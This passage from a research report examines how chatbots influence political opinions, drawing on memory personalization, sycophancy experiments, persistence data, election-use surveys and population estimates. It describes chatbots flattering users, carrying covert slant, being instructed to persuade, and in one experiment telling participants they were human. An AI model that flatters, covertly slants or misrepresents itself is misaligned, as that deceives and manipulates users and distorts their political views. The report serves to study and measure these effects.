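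With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Based on the report's other figures, that is a little under 0.1 points on a scale six points long, or between 1% and 2% of the scale's length. The change was mostly in what the answers emphasized, not in their sources or tone. Only 2 of the 576 answers to voting questions endorsed a candidate outright, both with memory on. In one case, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with memory on.

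The average effect is small, and the analysis is preliminary. But the design isolates the effect of memory because every participant sends the researchers' questions. If participants wrote their own, their wording would also have an effect.

Chatbots adapt much more when people state their views in the same conversation. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Joan Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The scripted users talked about their views for several turns before asking a question such as whether abortion should be legal. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives.

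| How users on opposite sides differed | What researchers tested | Gap between the answers they got, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| terms in the question | ten models, political questions | 18.5 |
| premise of the question | ten models, political questions | 28.5 |
| views stated earlier in the conversation | GPT-5.5, abortion | 36 |
| ChatGPT's memory of past conversations | 160 accounts, election questions | about 3 |

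The last figure is twice the shift toward a user's own party, because Democrats' and Republicans' answers moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 also took a position more often than the other five systems Timoneda tested. Google's Gemma took no position on abortion in any of its 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. A user's politics can therefore affect whether they get an opinion at all, and a study of only the answers that took a position would miss this.

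The systems changed their answers less on settled questions. All six condemned Nazism, whoever was asking. Four gave climate skeptics almost the same answer as people who accepted the science, while Gemma often declined to answer skeptics and Grok moved partway toward their view. Yet all six adapted to users' opinions on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. So they can all tailor answers to the user, and how much they do so on political subjects depends on how developers have trained and configured them.

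Memory may also weaken a latent slant for some users. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, through its memory and custom instructions, and then asked it eight questions on other subjects. The answers varied with the politics the statements implied. Answers to a user with no history were closest to those for left-leaning users. Personalization would therefore change the answers a conservative gets more than those a liberal gets, and bring them closer to what the conservative already thinks. The pro-Biden lean that Potter and colleagues measured might have had less effect on Trump supporters if they had used their own accounts.

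### Sycophancy

This adapting is related to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Chatbots do this partly because developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy matters for forecasts because it can reverse the direction of a chatbot's influence.

Suppose two equal groups of users have opinions that average 30 and 70 on a scale where 100 is the most conservative answer. A conservative chatbot that moves everyone 3 points to the right leaves them at 33 and 73. The overall average rises from 50 to 53, and the gap between the groups stays at 40. A sycophantic chatbot that moves everyone 3 points toward their own side leaves them at 27 and 73. The overall average stays at 50, but the gap grows to 46. A researcher who looked only at the average treatment effect would conclude that the second chatbot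 had no effect.

A chatbot can be both slanted and sycophantic. A Democrat might ask a covertly conservative chatbot a loaded question, get a fairly liberal answer and become more liberal. If the researchers recorded only the chatbot's hidden instructions, this would look like backfire. But the Democrat moved toward what the chatbot wrote, which is ordinary persuasion. Researchers can tell the two apart only by scoring the slant of each conversation.

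The most direct evidence on political opinions is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues. It covers three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people first rated their position on an issue, such as their support for gun control, and how certain they were. They were then randomly assigned to talk with an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs or one instructed to challenge them.

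The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their confidence, and people enjoyed the validation. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' warning about people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI." Users who don't notice sycophancy have no reason to become suspicious, and the more successful warnings worked by making people suspicious.

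People's preference for agreement could also produce selective exposure over time. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That research was about personal conduct rather than politics, but users trusted and preferred the more agreeable models, as Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*. People who keep returning to the chatbot that agrees with them could end up with a partisan source without having looked for one.

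But sycophantic answers don't always push people further toward their own side. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences, such as voting or choosing a partner. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Human Progress, the AI flattered people and gave them more reasons for their initial leaning than against it. Yet on average its advice moved them away from that leaning, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. A more sycophantic version largely lost this moderating effect on people's certainty but didn't clearly polarize them.

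The two results are compatible if new reasons affect people more than familiar ones. People can usually think of reasons for their own view. An answer that mostly supports them may still include the first good objection they have heard, and that objection could have more effect than several familiar arguments. On this account, sycophancy polarizes people only when the chatbot leaves out the other side, as one instructed to validate them might. The everyday chatbot in the decision experiment wasn't that one-sided. Most of the decisions in that experiment weren't partisan, though, so the moderating effect may not carry over to issues such as gun control.

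### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have combined a choice between slanted chatbots, a measure of people's opinions on policies, and random assignment that separates the chatbot's effect from differences between the people who choose it. The second experiment by He and colleagues comes closest. When people chose their own chatbot, their trust in true headlines rose by 27 scale points if the chatbot correctly called them true, compared with 23 points in the main experiment, where people had no choice. Trust in false headlines fell by 21 points, compared with 20 in the main experiment.

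Choice therefore made little difference to how much people followed the chatbot. But the two experiments had different participants, and trusting a headline is different from holding an opinion about a policy. The second experiment also never limited people to a chatbot they hadn't preferred, so it can't show how people respond to a chatbot they would have avoided.

Research on emotional support offers a better study design. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked people whether they would rather talk with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. People who got the partner they had chosen felt more empathy from it. Participants rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen AI. If the researchers had ignored preferences, they would have averaged these groups together and missed the difference.

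A political version could combine this approach with the marijuana experiment:

1. People rate several policies, some familiar and some obscure. They say whether they would rather use a left-leaning chatbot, a right-leaning one or one that only gives cooking advice.
2. After unrelated tasks, half of them choose a chatbot, and the other half get one at random.
3. Within each half, chance decides who writes their own questions and who sends questions that another participant wrote.
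4. Chance also decides whether the chatbot receives a summary of the user's politics, which stands in for memory.
5. The researchers score the slant of every answer and ask people about the policies again.

The half of participants assigned a chatbot at random would show how each slanted chatbot affects people who would have avoided it. Comparing people's own questions with questions borrowed from others would show how much users steer the answers, and whether that weakens or reverses the slant. Studying covert bias would require a second version of the experiment, where the descriptions of the chatbots don't reveal their politics. Comparing who uses each chatbot in the two versions would show how much being able to see the slant protects people.

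Such an experiment would have to be large if chatbots were no more persuasive than articles. A common rule of thumb for having an 80% chance of detecting an effect is

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

In the marijuana experiment, the standard deviation was about 22 scale points. With that much variation, detecting an effect of 3.5 points would take about 630 people for each combination of chatbot and preference. If 28% of people preferred the left-leaning chatbot, the same share that chose MSNBC, the randomly assigned half would need about 6,750 people and the whole experiment about 13,500. The marijuana experiment had only about 340 people per combination among those who preferred MSNBC, which helps explain why its result for them was unclear.

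If the two slanted chatbots left people 9 points apart, about 100 people per combination would be enough to detect the difference, and the whole experiment would need roughly 2,000. Testing whether the effect depends on who wrote the questions would require more people.

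## Do the shifts last, and how large would they be outside experiments?

About a month after people talked with a chatbot, between a third and three-fifths of the shift in their opinions remained. In an experiment that tested both a chatbot and a persuasive video, their effects lasted equally well. Chatbots' effect on the whole public is probably far smaller than in these experiments, because most people don't ask chatbots about elections, and of those who do, few seem to be talking to one instructed to persuade them.

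### How quickly do campaign ads wear off?

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known test of how long the effects of campaign ads last. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, the incumbent's campaign let the researchers randomize when its television ads started in each media market and how many ran. A daily poll of about 1,000 voters measured support for the governor. The ads clearly raised it, but most of the effect was gone about a week later.

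Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, found a similar pattern for ads in the 2000 presidential election and in the 2006 elections for lower offices. Most of the ads' effect faded quickly, though part of the presidential effect lasted at least six weeks. Ads for lower offices had larger effects at first, but these faded faster and more completely.

They suggest that voters form preferences in two ways. Some rely on what they can remember when asked for their opinion, as in Zaller's model, so an ad stops affecting them once they forget it. Others adjust their overall impression of a candidate as they watch, and that impression can outlast their memory of the ad.

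Chatbots' effects on policy opinions have lasted longer than one would expect from these two studies. If the effects faded as the studies imply, most of the shift would disappear within days or weeks, especially on unfamiliar subjects, where it starts out largest.

### A month after the conversation

The most useful follow-up is in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), because the study also tested a message from a human. In December 2024, 5,198 Americans either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should pay in-state college tuition, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watched an unrelated video. The researchers measured opinions by averaging the answers to three questions about immigrants' access to public benefits, and asked the questions again five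 weeks later.

| Message | What researchers measured | Effect at first | Effect about a month later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (Chen and colleagues) | average of three policy questions | 9.1 scale points | 5.2 scale points | 57% |
| Teacher's video (Chen and colleagues) | average of three policy questions | 8.7 scale points | 4.9 scale points | 56% |
| Chatbot or video (Chen and colleagues) | share who support in-state tuition | about 13 percentage points | about 5 percentage points | about 38% |
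| GPT-4o conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | agreement with a policy | about 9 scale points | 3 to 4 scale points | 36% to 42% |

The chatbot and the video had nearly the same initial effect, and their effects faded at nearly the same rate. The chatbot told some participants it was human, but this made no detectable difference initially or later.

The 57% and the 38% come from the same experiment. They could differ because people who had barely crossed to the supporting side slipped back, or because the shift on the tuition question faded faster than the shifts on the other two. The 57% is also imprecise. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, the true share could be between about 40% and 75%, so the estimate doesn't clearly conflict with the result from Hackenburg and colleagues.

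Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for presidential candidates and found that about a third of the 2-to-3-point effect remained at follow-up. A chatbot's lasting effect on views of a presidential candidate is therefore about 1 point or less, which is about the size of an ad's immediate effect.

The effect of the teacher's video lasted much longer than that of the Texas ads, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues asked people about a policy, while the Texas poll was about candidates. The Texas ads also competed with other campaign messages, while few people would have heard much about in-state tuition over Christmas. In addition, Chen's participants were told to pay careful attention to the video. None of these reasons depends on whether the message came from a chatbot. Conversation doesn't seem to make a shift last longer either, since GPT-4o's short texts and conversations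 had nearly equal effects after a month.

Fisher's experiment on covert slant and Potter's on latent slant measured opinions in the same session as the conversation. The follow-up data therefore come from experiments in which chatbots argued openly for a position. Shifts caused by slanted answers to a user's own questions might last longer if people remember the answers as facts, or fade sooner if people asked out of idle curiosity.

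### Who answered the second survey?

In Chen's experiment, 3,412 people, or 66% of the original participants, completed the follow-up, and they kept 57% of the initial shift. If the others had shifted just as far at first but kept none of it, the share remaining among all participants would be 0.66 × 57%, or about 37%. That assumption is pessimistic, but people who skip a follow-up survey may well have also paid less attention to the message.

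Dropout biases the results more if it differs between the groups. If people who disliked arguing with a chatbot were less likely to return, the remaining chatbot users would seem more persuaded than the original group was. Researchers therefore check, as Chen and colleagues did, whether similar numbers and kinds of people dropped out of each group.

Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just heard several arguments for in-state tuition and is then asked about it can easily guess the purpose of the study. Five weeks later, that guess probably has less influence on their answers, so the shift that remains is better evidence of a real change of mind than the immediate one. It isn't conclusive, because people can remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent.

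The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr is further evidence that politeness isn't the main explanation. Their notice stated which position the chatbot would defend. If participants had mostly been trying to please, the notice should have made that easier, but the shift halved. Politeness may still explain part of the shift, because the notice described the chatbot's goal rather than the researchers'.

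If part of the immediate effect was politeness, real persuasion lasts longer than the table suggests. Suppose 2 of the chatbot's 9.1 points were politeness and had vanished by the second survey. The real effect would then have been 7.1 points, of which 5.2 (73%) remained.

### Repeated conversations

These experiments measured one conversation, but people who ask a chatbot about politics may do so many times. If they have one such conversation a month, and the same share of each shift survives until the next, the shifts add up to

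long-run shift = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − share remaining after a month)

With an effect of 2 scale points and 40% remaining, this comes to 2 ÷ 0.6, or 3.3 points just after each conversation and 1.3 points just before the next. The formula assumes that the tenth conversation persuades as much as the first. That is unlikely if the chatbot keeps giving the same arguments, so 3.3 points is probably an upper limit for this example.

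Television also reaches people repeatedly. The Fox News estimates covered up to four years of viewing, and people who watch every week have little time to forget what they saw. A television channel may therefore be a better precedent than an ad for a chatbot with a consistent slant, but only for people who regularly ask the chatbot about politics.

### How many people ask chatbots about elections?

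In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, 40% of respondents to a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center had used AI for election-related information.

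Question wording probably explains most of this difference. Pew Research Center asked about chatbots and one set of elections, whereas the 40% covers AI and election information more broadly. The estimates also depend on whether rare use counts. When Pew asked in 2025 how often people got news from chatbots, 9% said often or sometimes and another 16% said rarely, so the total is 25% if rare use is included. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves up to 44% who had done so at least occasionally, which is close to the 40%.

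Other surveys measure intentions, which people don't always act on. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of voters in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots. That survey recruited people through online ads and text messages, which may reach those who are more comfortable with technology, while Pew draws its panel at random.

People can also get political information from AI without opening a chatbot. In a February 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), 49% of adults said they used chatbots and 13% used them for news, but 60% read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Someone who searches for a candidate's name and reads the summary may not think of this as asking AI about the election.

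The 8% is therefore the better figure for people who deliberately ask a chatbot about a current election, and 40% is closer to the share who have ever received such information from AI. What they ask also matters for persuasion. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the October survey, reports that among the 8%, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults. Use was also more common among people under 50 (11%) than among older people (4%), who vote at higher rates.

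### What chatbots told voters in 2026

Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily expose someone to a slant. Several groups audited chatbots before the 2026 midterms, but most looked for errors rather than partisan bias.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the largest audit, covering 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven chatbots and AI search tools. Most of the questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what voters type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. In the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election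 website less than half the time. Such errors could make people lose their vote, but they don't necessarily favor a party.

The citations come closer to measuring slant. In Gardner's audit, local and regional news made up 17% of the 1.6 million citations, national news 10.8% and campaign websites 4.6%. When the question repeated an attack on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets rose to only 8.3%. Gardner attributes the change to the question rather than the chatbot, which fits the earlier evidence that users' wording influences the answers.

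All of these attack questions were about Democratic candidates, so the audit can't show whether chatbots treat attacks on Republicans the same way. Citations are also an imperfect guide to slant, because a chatbot can cite a partisan website to reject its claim, or cite a neutral one and quote only the facts that suit one side.

Audits of chatbots' answers have found partisan differences. Vivek (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* that six chatbots handled political questions very differently, and some had a clearer slant than others. The Algorithms+Elections Project, the Princeton team that sent questions through people's own ChatGPT accounts, gives an example from Ohio. A Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory on and −1.5 with memory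 off, which is halfway from neutral to the Democratic end of the scale.

One answer shows that an ordinary question can produce a noticeable slant without any hidden instruction from the researchers, but not how far ChatGPT leans on average. The Princeton team measured the answers, not whether they changed anyone's opinion, so any estimate of the effect on voters has to use results from experiments such as Potter's.

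### Persuading people and getting them to listen

Chen and colleagues apply Zaller's distinction between receiving and accepting a message to chatbots. Forced exposure guarantees that people receive the message, but a campaign has to pay for that:

cost per vote gained = cost of reaching one person ÷ average effect on a person reached

Chen and colleagues measured the cost of recruiting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including a few cents for running the model. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the total cost per conversation to $2.64, and recruiting through the survey website Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation. They compared these costs with those of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, at $50 per thousand showings.

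| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through unpaid invitations on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through paid invitations on Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but this depends heavily on the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would have only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, while the chatbot would keep 100%. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked about the video, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the video's lasting effect is 0.7 points and a vote costs about $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per vote.

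The experts' discount was for ads, so it may not apply to people who choose to start a conversation. But using the full survey effect probably overstates the shift. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that people who came through Meta seemed less engaged or less persuadable than those from Prolific. Their claim that chatbots cost less per vote is therefore weak. They have stronger evidence that users are hard to attract. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, only 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot two or more messages.

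That obstacle applies to a campaign that has to find an audience for its own chatbot. The company behind a popular chatbot already has an audience. If the company added a covert slant, the slant would reach everyone who asked a political question, at almost no extra cost. Its reach would then be limited by how many people ask, rather than by how many a campaign can afford to recruit.

### A rough estimate for the whole population

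These pieces can be combined into an estimate of how far a slant would move average opinion:

population shift = share of people exposed × effect of the slant on them × share of the effect remaining

The table applies this formula to several sets of assumptions. The 2-point effect is roughly what Potter and colleagues found for latent slant in conversations about Biden and Trump. The 10-point effect is about what Lin and colleagues found when a chatbot argued openly about a ballot measure. Having 40% of the effect remain is typical after a month, and the 100% figure is for people who ask a chatbot just before they vote.

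| Assumed situation | Share exposed | Effect, in scale points | Share remaining | Population shift, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent slant, presidential candidates, a month before voting | 8% | 2 | 40% | 0.06 |
| The same, with the broadest measure of use | 40% | 2 | 40% | 0.32 |
| Latent slant, presidential candidates, just before voting | 8% | 2 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, ballot measure, just before voting | 8% | 10 | 100% | 0.8 |
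| The same, with the broadest measure of use | 40% | 10 | 100% | 4 |

The first row is the closest to ordinary chatbot use in 2026. In Lin's experiments, voting intentions moved by roughly 0.7 percentage points for every point on the support scale, so a shift of 0.06 points would change the vote by about 0.04 percentage points. In a state with 4 million voters, that is about 1,800 votes, which would matter only in an extremely close race.

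The last row is about 60 times as large, but it is a worst case rather than a forecast. It would require 40% of people to ask a chatbot about the same ballot measure, and all of them to be using one instructed to persuade them. Far fewer people would ask about any particular measure. If 2% did, the shift would be 0.2 points.

If the assumptions are wrong, the estimate could be too high or too low. Aldahoul and colleagues found no detectable effect from models that weren't instructed to argue, and if that is typical, the first three rows should be close to zero. Participants in experiments talk about politics for several minutes because researchers pay them to, while a real user might read two sentences and close the window. But people who ask a question because they want to know the answer may be more attentive than survey participants, and may ask more than once.

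The formula also doesn't account for who consults a chatbot. Undecided voters moved further than Trump or Biden supporters in Potter's experiment. The effect per user should therefore be higher than the sample average if undecided voters are more likely to consult a chatbot, and lower if most users are committed partisans checking a rumor.

### When do slants cancel out?

The table assumes that everyone exposed gets the same slant. If people use chatbots that lean in different directions, the average effect is

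average shift among users = share using left-leaning chatbots × their effect − share using right-leaning chatbots × their effect

Suppose every chatbot moves its users by 2 points in the direction it leans. If left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots each have half of all political conversations, the average shift is zero, even though each user has moved. If one left-leaning product has 80% of the conversations and the others lean right, the average shift is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 points to the left. If all the products lean left, the average shift is 2 points to the left, however many products there are.

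Outside experiments, chatbot use is fairly concentrated. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and 17% used Copilot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share had risen from 34% a year earlier. People can use several chatbots, and the survey covers every kind of use, so these figures don't show which chatbots people talk to about politics. But a consistent slant in ChatGPT would reach more people than one in any rival.

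Competition among chatbots may not help much either. Nearly all the models that Potter and colleagues tested favored Biden, whichever company had developed them. Slants from similar training are likely to point the same way, so they add up across products. Slants toward each user's own party, such as those from ChatGPT's memory or from sycophancy, can cancel out when averaged across users.

A chatbot can also lean in different directions from one answer to the next, for example left on rent control and right on policing. These slants wouldn't add up to a general shift toward one party, but the slant on rent control could still affect a vote on that issue alone.

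Competing messages are harder to account for. Suppose a chatbot moves a voter 2 points toward one candidate, and an ad that would have run anyway moves the voter 1.2 points back. The voter ends up 0.8 points from the starting position, but without the chatbot would have moved 1.2 points the other way, so the chatbot still made a 2-point difference. Competition shrinks the chatbot's effect only if each argument counts for less when people have more to weigh, or if opponents respond to what the chatbot is telling people.

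The Texas governor's rivals could watch his television ads and respond to them. A slanted chatbot gives its answers in private and words them differently each time, so a rival campaign would need something like the Princeton audit to find out what it had to respond to.
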